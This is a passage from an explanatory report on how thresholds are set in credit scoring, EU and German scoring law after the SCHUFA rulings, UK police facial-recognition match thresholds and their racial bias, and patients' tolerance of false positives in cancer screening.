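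The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, and two lawsuits are challenging it. The first is National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Its plaintiffs include BLDS and SolasAI, which analyse lending for discrimination and so have a commercial interest as well as expertise. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and the last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit in October. They allege that the Bureau has abandoned a tool against discrimination that is unintended or hard to prove, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

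The Bureau argues that the Act prohibits only intentional discrimination. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, the case may reach the Supreme Court and the Bureau may well win, because the Act lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims. The Bureau's reading could be correct even if the policy is bad. In that case, Congress would have to restore the test.

Other laws still apply to some cutoffs. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and the CFPB's rule can't change that Act. States also have their own laws. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, who alleged, among other things, that it had failed to test its AI underwriting for unfair effects. A national lender may therefore keep looking for alternatives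 to satisfy the strictest states.

### Different cutoffs for different groups

Computer scientists have studied a more direct remedy, giving each group its own cutoff. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, compared several ways of doing this with 301,536 credit scores from 2003. They call these FICO scores, although they were similar scores sold by TransUnion. They divided people into Asian, black, Hispanic and white groups, and counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account.

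The researchers inferred the relative cost of a default from lenders' behaviour. They took a credit score of 620 as a typical cutoff for a loan at a good rate. In their data, that score corresponded to a default rate of 18%, so they assumed that a default costs a lender about 4.6 times (82/18) as much as refusing a good borrower.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants in one group would repay, and 700 of 1,000 in another. Equal approval rates could mean approving 600 people from each group. "Equal opportunity", as the researchers define it, means approving the same share of the applicants who would repay in each group. If that share is 80%, the lender approves 720 applicants who would repay in the first group and 560 in the second. "Equalised odds" also requires the share of would-be defaulters who are approved to be the same across groups. The table shows the profit from each rule in the 2003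 data.

| Rule | Where the lender sets the cutoff | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | For each group, where 18% of its members default | 100% |
| Single cutoff | Same score for everyone, where 18% of all people default | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Approves the same share of good borrowers in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Also approves the same share of defaulters in each group | 80.2% |
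| Equal approval rates | Approves the same share of each group | 69.8% |

A lender that wants the highest profit has to set slightly different cutoffs for different groups, because people with the same score defaulted at different rates depending on their group. But a lender that ignores race gives up less than 1% of that profit. Requiring equal opportunity reduces profit by about 7%, and requiring equal approval rates reduces it by about 30%, largely because the lender has to approve more people who will default or refuse more who will repay.

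Hardt and colleagues favour equal opportunity partly because it costs the lender money when its model predicts badly for one group, which gives the lender a reason to improve the model. That incentive is attractive, but fairness policies can also harm borrowers. Liu, Dean and colleagues used the same kind of data and found that equal approval rates can lower a disadvantaged group's average score, because the lender approves too many people who go on to default. Equal opportunity can also lower the group's average score in some conditions. But either policy can help the group where the profit rule is far too strict.

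Later evidence suggests that much of the problem lies in the scores. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found that credit scores predict default less precisely for historically underserved groups, mainly because their credit files contain less information. They estimate that making the scores equally precise would roughly halve the gaps in mortgage approval rates. A new cutoff can't make the scores more precise, as with the Philips mammograms in St. Gallen.

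US lenders could not openly adopt most of these rules. Setting a cutoff by race is intentional discrimination, and Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about race except for mortgages. The main exception was special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders use easier standards for groups that would otherwise struggle to get credit. The CFPB's 2026 rule bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for such a programme.

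### What a refused applicant learns

A lender that refuses an application must send an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days. The notice must give the main reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Under Regulation B, the lender must name the factors that mattered, such as high card balances or a short credit history, rather than state only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

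If the lender used a credit score from an outside company, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose that score, the range of possible scores and the main factors that lowered it. An applicant might learn that their score was 604 on a scale from 300 to 850. The lender doesn't have to disclose whether its cutoff was 610 or 700, or how many good borrowers it expects to refuse. An applicant who corrects an error in their credit file therefore can't tell whether the correction would have changed the decision.

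In one official method for choosing which reasons to give, the lender compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the cutoff and lists the factors on which the applicant fell furthest behind. A lender using this method must therefore know exactly how the cutoff affected the applicant, but the notice need not state the cutoff.

Automated mortgage underwriting widens the gap. The Fair Credit Reporting Act's definition of a credit score excludes ratings by mortgage systems that consider factors besides credit, such as the down payment. If a lender refuses an applicant after a poor result from Desktop Underwriter, the applicant may therefore receive only an ordinary credit score. That score no longer has a minimum, and it doesn't show how far the applicant was from meeting Fannie Mae's new standard.

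Some mortgage cutoffs are public, including the FHA's minimums and those in the rule sheets that lenders publish for brokers. Lenders seldom publish cutoffs for credit cards and personal loans, perhaps because they worry that rivals will copy the cutoffs or that applicants will manipulate their scores. The second worry is partly justified, but many ways to raise a score, such as paying bills on time and reducing card debt, also make someone a better borrower.

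Researchers will also lose information about why lenders refuse small-business loans, because a separate CFPB rule of 1 May 2026 dropped the plan to collect lenders' reasons. The CFPB argued that reporting raises the cost of credit.

### How much discretion lenders should have

Lenders have a good claim to choose the cutoff when they bear the losses. A bank that keeps its credit card loans pays for every default, and it knows its own costs better than a regulator does. The argument is weaker for mortgages, because the FHA may insure the loan or Fannie Mae may buy it. The insurer or buyer then has at least as good a claim as the lender. Since the FHA is a public agency, taxpayers also have a claim when it insures the loan.

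Competition should also help applicants. If one lender is too strict, another can profit by lending to the people it turns away, which is an advantage over a single national cutoff. But this works less well when lenders rely on the same scores and sell their loans to the same few buyers. They will then all reject a person with a misleadingly low score, so no lender will collect the evidence that the score was wrong.

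The need to protect depositors and the deposit insurance fund from reckless lending justifies limiting how many risky loans a bank can make relative to its capital, but it doesn't justify a cutoff stricter than safety or profit requires. Supervisors, insurers and mortgage buyers all watch for too many defaults, while nobody has a comparable duty to watch for too many refusals of people who would have repaid. Disparate-impact claims provided a partial check, but only where the refusals fell mainly on a protected group. Federal regulators no longer recognise those claims outside housing.

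## The SCHUFA ruling on who makes a credit decision

In December 2023, in a case about a loan refusal in Germany, the EU's highest court ruled that a company that calculates a credit score makes a decision itself if the lender relies heavily enough on the score. This can be true even when the lender buys the score and applies its own cutoff.

### A €5,000 loan

SCHUFA is a private company that scores people in Germany on how likely they are to pay what they owe. According to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), the company says it holds data on about 68 million people, almost the whole adult population.

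In July 2018, a woman known in the court papers as OQ applied to TeamBank for a €5,000 loan. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%. TeamBank classed this as "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of her missing a payment (PPC Land, *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*).

If the score is read as a probability, about 14 in 100 people like OQ would default. Under the profit rule, a lender with a cost ratio of 9 would refuse her, while one with a ratio of 4 would approve her, so SCHUFA's number alone couldn't determine whether she got the loan.

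OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score and asked it to delete data she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU Court of Justice.

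### Why the Court called the score a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21* explains that companies had generally assumed they could avoid Article 22 by having a person take the final step. At TeamBank, an employee took that step.

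The Court considered three conditions. The first was that there must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court concluded that the term was broad enough to cover calculating a credit score. The second condition, automated processing, was easy to meet because software produced the score.

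For the third condition, a significant effect, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' factual finding that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The Court therefore held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

The Court also worried about a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would have no right to an explanation from SCHUFA. The bank couldn't explain the score either, because lenders generally don't know how the scoring company calculated it.

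The argument about the gap in legal protection is more convincing than the one about the word "decision", since in ordinary language a probability isn't a decision. SCHUFA's defence resembles Jeffrey's view that scientists should supply probabilities and let others act on them. But dividing the work this way leaves the applicant with nobody who can explain the whole refusal.

### What Article 22 requires

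The Court reads Article 22 as a ban with three exceptions. A company may make an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on the contract or consent exception, the person must at least be able to contest it, give their point of view and get a human to intervene. The Court said that a law authorising such decisions must provide the same rights and require suitable statistical methods, as well as measures to minimise the risk of errors and prevent discrimination.

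The Wiesbaden court thought that only the second exception could apply to SCHUFA. But the German law on scoring covered the use of scores and not their production, so the judges seriously doubted that the law qualified. If it didn't, SCHUFA was breaking the ban.

The duty to minimise errors is hard to apply to a scoring company. The duty doesn't distinguish between refusing someone who would have repaid and lending to someone who defaults. SCHUFA can make its scores more accurate, but the balance between those two errors depends on the bank's cutoff.

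### Duties that depend on someone else's cutoff

One bank may refuse everyone below a certain score, while another weighs the same score against income and savings. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) welcomes the ruling but points out that, under it, the score would be a decision at the first bank and not at the second. SCHUFA has to inform people before it processes their data, when it may not know how its customers will use the score. As one solution, the article suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision.

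*Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“* (Hoffmann, 2023) likewise credits the ruling with preventing gaps in protection, but notes that the ruling does not settle when a score stops being decisive or how a company could prove this.

In *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, Boardman and Lölfing, lawyers at Bird & Bird, say they think the ruling rests on a "questionable premise" because, in their experience, scoring companies typically tell lenders in their contracts not to rely on the score alone.

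The test does create uncertainty, but a contract shows only what lenders are supposed to do, and the Wiesbaden finding was about what banks did. SCHUFA also knew a lot about how TeamBank lent money. It had supplied a scoring model made for TeamBank's loans that drew on the bank's own default records, and TeamBank requested the score for every application. That makes it hard to describe SCHUFA as a distant supplier of information.

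The ruling gives scoring companies a reason to discourage heavy reliance on their scores. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* warns banks that using the score as a knock-out criterion could trigger Article 22. To avoid this, a bank should be able to show that it assesses the whole application and gives the score only a supporting role.

That could help people with low scores and large savings. But a bank could make its score look less decisive without changing who gets a loan. Suppose 100 applicants fall below its cutoff and staff approve two of them, so the bank refuses 98%. It then raises the cutoff so that 200 applicants fall below it, and staff approve the 100 additional people along with the original two. The bank now refuses 49% of those below the cutoff, although the same people get loans.

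The Court didn't say what share of refusals would count as "almost all", and this example suggests that a fixed percentage would be easy to evade. Comparing approval rates at every score would be better, because a sharp jump would reveal the real cutoff even if the bank claimed a different one.

### Proving that the score was decisive

German courts disagreed about how much an applicant has to prove. PayTechLaw describes a regional court in Bayreuth that presumed the score was decisive unless SCHUFA could show otherwise and awarded the claimant €3,000. Higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich wanted specific evidence that the score had determined the individual decision. They were reluctant to presume this partly because lenders are legally required to consider other factors, such as income.

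Those duties barely cover refusals, because their purpose is to stop banks from lending to people who can't repay. A bank can comply with them and still refuse everyone below a cutoff without looking at their payslips. Since 20 November 2026, German lenders may make an ordinary consumer loan only if the borrower will probably be able to meet the obligations, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a parliamentary committee report. The report gives no percentage for "probably" and mentions no matching duty to lend to people who will probably repay. OQ, at 86%, would seem to be one of those people.

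In October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent four cases about SCHUFA scores back to a court in Dresden, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports. One claimant had received an unexplained table in which the probabilities SCHUFA sent to a single bank ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%. According to Pfitzer's *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (2026), the court made it much easier to prove that a score was decisive, because showing that the refusal came soon after SCHUFA sent the score can be enough.

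Journalists disagreed about who had won. The headline of taz's *Urteil des Bundesgerichtshofs* (2026) was that SCHUFA must become more transparent, while Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, called the ruling a decision in favour of the data collectors. Both are partly right, since people can demand more information, but only if the score was decisive for the contract.

The easier standard of proof seems fair, because an applicant can't see how the bank reached its decision. But timing only suggests that the bank looked at the score, not that the score fell below a cutoff. The bank could settle this from its own records, but when PayTechLaw reviewed the case law, claimants had sued only SCHUFA.

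### What the explanation must contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU Court ruled on what explanations must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

The Court held that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the automated decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company has to explain the procedure and principles it applied but doesn't have to disclose the algorithm, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) adds that a company claiming a trade secret must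 show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which assesses the claim.

In late 2025, the Wiesbaden court applied this ruling to OQ's case, more than seven years after TeamBank refused her loan. PPC Land reports that SCHUFA must tell her which data it used, rank the factors by influence and explain how changes in the data would alter the score, but that it can keep its formulas secret. The court let the commissioner choose how to enforce this and allowed an appeal.

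SCHUFA must also explain why 85.96% counted as "significantly increased to high risk". This nearly requires it to explain a threshold, because somebody decided where that risk class begins. But the bank's cutoff may differ from the boundary of the risk class. OQ could learn that a change in her data would raise her score to 88% and still not know whether TeamBank lends at 88%.

### Germany's new scoring law

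On 20 November 2026, Germany replaced its old scoring rule with section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act. The new section uses the exception in Article 22 of the GDPR for decisions that national law authorises. It allows companies to produce and use scores that predict people's behaviour, including whether they will pay their debts, but sets no cutoff or maximum error rate.

The section bars scores from using someone's age, sex, name, address, social media data or bank account transactions, or sensitive data such as health information. Bitkom (2026), a digital industry association, objected to the absolute bans on address and account data, partly because it feared they would hinder fraud prevention. The committee replied that the section does not cover separate fraud checks that use addresses.

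The bans may also make scores less accurate. If account data helps to distinguish good borrowers from bad ones, removing it worsens the ROC curve, so lenders will make more errors of at least one kind wherever they set the cutoff. Parliament could reasonably accept more errors to protect privacy and prevent discrimination, but the committee's reasons include no estimate of the increase.

A company that produces scores must disclose, on request, the data and criteria it used, the weights of the most influential criteria, the recipients of the score and how informative the score is. The committee suggests measuring informativeness with the Gini coefficient, which in credit scoring is usually twice the area under the ROC curve minus 1, so an area of 0.80 gives a Gini of 0.60. The coefficient measures how well the score ranks people overall, but not how many good borrowers a particular bank turns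 away.

Section 37a also lets people contest a decision based on a score, give their point of view and have a human decide. Each company answers for its own decisions, so SCHUFA reviews the score and the bank reviews the refusal. This division makes sense because a SCHUFA employee can correct a wrong entry but can't lower the bank's cutoff. The new disclosure duty covers only companies that produce scores, so a bank that just buys them doesn't have to reveal its cutoff under this section.

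In its cost estimate, the committee assumes about 20,000 challenges a year, each taking 15 minutes. It expects only about a dozen companies to be affected, so the estimate seems to leave out challenges to most lenders. Fifteen minutes may be enough to find an error in someone's data, but it is hardly enough to reconsider a borderline loan application.

### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would have made clear that a company can use an automated decision even where a human could have made it. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the amendment would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

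By March 2026, member states appeared to have dropped the change in a draft compromise, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the package's separate AI part in May, but the two parts had "diverged sharply" by June, as Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports. The EU does not appear to have amended Article 22 since then.

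### A public score and a private cutoff

SCHUFA has since made its scoring much easier to understand. In March 2026, it introduced a score based on 12 criteria instead of more than 250 possible factors. It publishes the points for each criterion, so people can now calculate their own score.

Some consumers are unhappy with their scores. One man told a consumer advice centre that he had no debts and more than €300,000 in cash, and felt that his score of 695 had harmed him. Others complained about losing points for moving house or switching providers. Vzbv warns that such cases can't show how common these problems are.

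The new score will replace six separate scores for different industries, including banks, telecommunications and retail. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, about 25% of companies have switched, and SCHUFA expects about 50% to have done so by the end of 2026. Once both have switched, a phone company and a bank will receive the same score for the same person. They should often use different cutoffs, because a €10 monthly contract and a €5,000 loan involve different gains and losses.

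Vzbv wants lawmakers to find a way for people to learn how scoring affects whether they get a loan or a phone contract. Lenders could publish their cutoffs, or their approval rates for each range of scores. The usual worry that people will manipulate their scores is weaker here because SCHUFA has already published how to gain points.

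## Match thresholds in police facial recognition

Police in the UK use facial recognition software to suggest who the person in a picture might be. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and the police set the threshold a score must reach to count as a possible match. A lower threshold gives them more leads, but it also brings more innocent people to their attention, and those people have no say in where it is set.

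### From a similarity score to a possible match

In a retrospective search, an officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, often from CCTV or a phone. The software compares it with photographs that the police took of people in custody. The Police National Database holds about 19 million of these, and forces run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system.

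The software returns a list of candidates ranked by score. The police can limit the length of the list and can also set a minimum score. Limiting the length isn't enough, because someone will always be at the top of the list, even if the suspect has never been in custody. With a minimum score, the software can return an empty list when no candidate scores high enough.

Live facial recognition scans people as they walk past a camera and compares their faces with a watchlist. A similarity score above the threshold triggers an alert, and an officer decides whether to stop the person. In March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using it, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office.

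Database searches and live scanning put different people at risk. A false positive in a database search affects someone whose photograph the police took after an arrest, which may have been years ago and may not have led to a conviction. In live scanning, it affects a passer-by straight away. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes the case of Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime whom cameras in London wrongly identified. Officers didn't arrest him, but he says they detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

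Live scanning needs a very low false positive rate because hardly anyone in a crowd is on the watchlist. *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* (Jacques, 2025) reports that 13.3 million faces were scanned in 613 deployments, or about 21,700 per deployment. At that scale, a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 22 false alerts per deployment. The Metropolitan Police reported a far lower rate, with ten false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. Eight of the ten false alerts involved black people.

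### Amazon's default

In July 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photographs of every member of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members. Nearly 40% of them were people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress. The ACLU used Amazon's default match threshold of 80%.

Amazon replied that an 80% threshold was suitable for tasks such as recognising objects, but that police should use 99%. It ran its own comparison at 99%, with a larger set of faces, and reported no false matches.

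Amazon was right that a test at 80% doesn't show how the software performs at 99%. But it had shipped the software set to 80% and only recommended 99% to police. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, an early customer, told the news site Gizmodo in 2019 that it didn't use a threshold. Amazon could have required 99% in its contracts with police forces, or locked the threshold as IDx did for its eye test. Instead, it suspended police use of Rekognition's face comparison in 2020.

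The Metropolitan Police has also used a vendor's default threshold for live scanning, 0.60 on NEC's NeoFace software. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested NeoFace in its *Equitability study* (2023). The trade publication ID Tech reports that differences between groups were not statistically significant at 0.60, but that a significant racial imbalance appeared at 0.58 and below. There was one false positive at 0.62 and none at 0.64. On this evidence the default was acceptable, but a force that lowered it slightly to get more alerts could have introduced a bias without knowing it.

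### Testing the national database

The Home Office also asked the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) to test the Cognitec software that searches the Police National Database. For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), NPL used pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who weren't.

With no threshold, the software put the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The threshold therefore matters mainly when the person isn't in the database. The table shows, for each threshold, how often the software found the right person and how often it returned at least one false match for someone who wasn't in the database.

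| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Asian men | Asian women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.9% | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 38.5% | 15.8% | 20.9% |
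| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 71.6% | 38.6% | 48.0% |

Suppose the police run 1,000 searches for people in the database and 1,000 for people who aren't. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 finds 55 more of the right people and adds two searches with a false match. Going from 0.85 to 0.80 finds 16 more people and adds 25 such searches, which may still be worthwhile for serious crimes. Going from 0.80 to 0.75 finds five more people and adds 104 such searches, or about 21 for each additional person found.

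The Home Office has said that the setting police use finds the right person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, reaching that rate requires a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds, a search for a black woman is far more likely to return a false match than a search for a white woman. The difference is much too large to be due to chance, but the exact ratio at 0.80, almost 100 to one, is unreliable because the rate for white women is so close to zero and the test included only 60 black women.

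A high threshold also produces racial disparities. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the black ones. A missed match does not harm the suspect, but it may deny a victim justice.

False matches also depend on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated which groups the top candidates would come from at a threshold of 0.70, assuming that the police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests and that the suspect wasn't in the database. Black women account for about 1% of the arrests but would be 9% of the top candidates. For Asian men, the figures are 7% and 27%, and for white men, 69% and 29%. The test database had equal numbers from each group, so the shares will differ when the police search the real database.

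Error rates in police use may also differ from those in the test. The national database is about 100 times as large as the test database, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. But blurry CCTV pictures may get lower scores, which would reduce false matches and increase misses. The laboratory warned that police may have to adjust the threshold to suit the quality of their pictures.

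### The police raise the threshold, then lower it

Wilding and Boffey, reporting for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, obtained documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates UK forces. According to the documents, police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the Cognitec software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, black people and people aged 40 or under. The NPCC ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias.

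The NPCC reversed the decision the following month. Forces had complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", because the share of searches with a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%. In the documents, the NPCC acknowledged that the higher threshold significantly reduced the effects of bias, but judged that the change had harmed operations.

The Home Office published the laboratory's results in December 2025, more than a year later. It confirmed the bias but did not mention the reversal in its summary. Neither the Home Office nor the NPCC would tell the journalists what threshold the police were using.

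The drop from 56% to 14% may be less severe than it looks, because possible matches include false ones. At the higher threshold, at most 14% of searches found the right person. If that threshold still identified about 92% of the people it should have, as a threshold of 0.90 did in the laboratory, then the lower one found the right person in at most about 15% of searches. At least about 41% of searches at the lower threshold would then have returned only wrong people.

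The police may have lost much more than this suggests if their pictures were poor. If the higher threshold identified only a third of the right people, the lower one could have identified the right person in up to 42% of searches. The police could have followed up a sample of the lost leads to see how many were correct, but they do not appear to have published any such check.

The forces' complaint is serious, since a lost lead may mean that a rapist stays free. But the number of leads is a bad measure of success because every false match adds to it. Pete Fussey, who independently reviewed the Met's use of facial recognition, told the journalists that wrong matches also divert police resources. A police force therefore bears some of the harm from a low threshold, but not the harm to people its officers wrongly question.

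The regulators who might have spoken for those people didn't know about the bias. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was "disappointed" nobody had told it, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Police and crime commissioners, who hold forces to account locally, concluded that the police had started using the technology "without adequate safeguards in place", DIGIT reports.

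### Officers who check the matches

The Home Office's main defence is that the software never decides anything. A trained operator and then an investigating officer check each possible match, and the police must find other evidence before they act. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the national database, although nobody knows how many people they had wrongly questioned.

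If reviewers rejected nearly every false match, a low threshold would mostly waste police time. But NPL tested only the software, so its results don't show how many false matches reviewers remove. Experiments suggest that people find the task hard. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), participants tried to pick the right face, if it was there, from lists that a passport system had produced, and they got more than half the adult faces wrong. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, though specially trained examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate.

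Part of the difficulty is that the software picks out the faces most like the suspect's. In a database of 19 million images, an innocent person at the top of the list may look very much like the suspect.

Seeing the software's answer can also influence the reviewer. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin told volunteers that a computer or another person had already judged whether two faces matched. The volunteers became more likely to agree with that judgement. They were just as good as before at telling faces apart, but the earlier judgement changed how similar two faces had to look before they called them a match.

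Field evidence is less discouraging, but it still shows many errors. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed six of the Met's trials of live facial recognition, in which the software produced 42 matches that could be assessed. Officers rejected 16 of them, which spared some people a stop, and decided to act on the other 26. They lost four people in the crowd and stopped 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person. The software has improved since these trials.

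Looking for more evidence helps only if that evidence is independent of the face match. In 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after a facial recognition search suggested him as a match. A security contractor had also picked his photograph from a line-up, but she had seen only the CCTV footage, not the theft itself. If someone looks enough like the thief for the software to match them, a witness may well make the same mistake, so evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, such as phone records, is a better check.

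Human review can remove errors without reducing bias. At a threshold of 0.80, about 99 of every 1,000 searches for black women who aren't in the database return a false match, compared with about one in 1,000 for white women. If reviewers reject 90% of false matches in both groups, the ratio between the two rates stays the same. To reduce it, reviewers would have to be better at rejecting false matches of black women than those of white women, and the Home Office has published no evidence that they are.

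The police have also had reason to run more searches. In 2025, their inspectorate, HMICFRS, urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective facial recognition and to search for every available image before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. By November 2026, it was warning about how officers act on the results. iGuRu.gr's *Αναγνώριση προσώπου στη Βρετανία* (2026) reports that officers don't always seem to have clear instructions on whether a possible match justifies knocking on someone's door.

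### What courts and regulators have required

In the leading UK case on live facial recognition, Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police after its cameras scanned him in Cardiff. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had left its officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also held that the force had breached the Public Sector Equality Duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect different groups, because it had not tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

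The force had pointed out that an officer checked every match. The judges didn't accept this as a substitute for investigating the bias, and noted that people also misidentify faces. They did not set a threshold or a maximum error rate.

After this ruling, a force can't simply trust the vendor. But the equality duty mainly governs how a public body reaches a decision, so a force that has considered the error rates might still lawfully keep a low threshold. Fussey doubts that convenience would legally justify accepting bias. A court would probably want to see what the police gained from the lower threshold, and showing that would take better evidence than a count of leads.

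The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reported that Essex Police had paused live scanning after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, the ICO published its expectations for police in August 2026, including "lawful, proportionate and accountable deployment", and described mixed compliance among the forces it had audited. A force could agree with these expectations and still not know whether to set its match threshold at 0.80 or 0.90.

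### A new algorithm and a new law

The Home Office has bought new software from Idemia to replace Cognitec's. Updating the Cognitec software might have reduced the bias sooner, since Cognitec had already released better versions, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports results for Idemia's software on the same volunteers. The highest score for a wrong person was 3,051 and the lowest for the right person was 3,981, so any threshold between the two gave no errors for any group. This is much better than having to choose between bias and missed suspects. It is also better than setting a separate threshold for each group, as some researchers have proposed for credit.

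The gap between the scores may close in real use, because a database of 19 million images will contain closer lookalikes and CCTV pictures will be worse than the volunteers' photographs. The police would then have to choose between the two kinds of error again.

In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) set out the government's plans for a new law, including independent testing for bias, a statutory code of practice and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The Home Office had expected the new software to be in operation in 2026, but it will now be available to forces from 2027.

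The new software's bias depends on the match threshold, although the Home Office called it "without bias". At a threshold of 1,860, the software returned a false match in 15.6% of searches for black women who weren't in the database, compared with 7.9% of those for white women. A force that wanted more leads could move its threshold towards 1,860 unless the law or the code prevented it.

The government has not yet explained who would approve a change to the match threshold. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the government's plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked who will decide whether each use of the technology is effective and acceptable, and how national standards will emerge. The watchdog would be a better choice than the police because it gains nothing from extra leads. It could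 require forces to publish the threshold, report how many possible matches turn out to be wrong, and get its approval before lowering the threshold.

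## Thresholds chosen by the people affected

Someone who goes for cancer screening risks both a needless biopsy and a missed cancer, so they have good reason to want a say in the threshold, but they hardly ever get one. Doctors have had a formula since 1975 for turning a patient's own view of the harms into a threshold, but Dominitz and Manski searched the later literature and found that the formula has mostly been ignored in practice.

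### How many false positives people accept

*US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results* (Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues, 2000) reports on a questionnaire posted to 800 US women in 1997. Among 479 respondents who had never had breast cancer, 63% would accept 500 or more false positives for each life that mammography saves, and 37% would accept 10,000 or more. The researchers estimated the actual number at 30 to 200 per life saved.

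Answers like these would justify thresholds that no programme uses. In Grampian, the vendor's preset threshold produced about 762 false positives for each extra cancer detected and would have recalled nearly half of all women. Even if detecting those cancers saved a life in only one case in ten, more than a third of the women in the survey would apparently have accepted that threshold.

The 76 women who had been through a biopsy that found no cancer were just as tolerant of false positives. This suggests that the women's tolerance didn't come from inexperience, even though 92% of the women overall thought that mammography could not harm a woman without breast cancer. However, according to *The WISDOM Study*, a single false positive can cause distress for up to three years and reduces later attendance by 37%.

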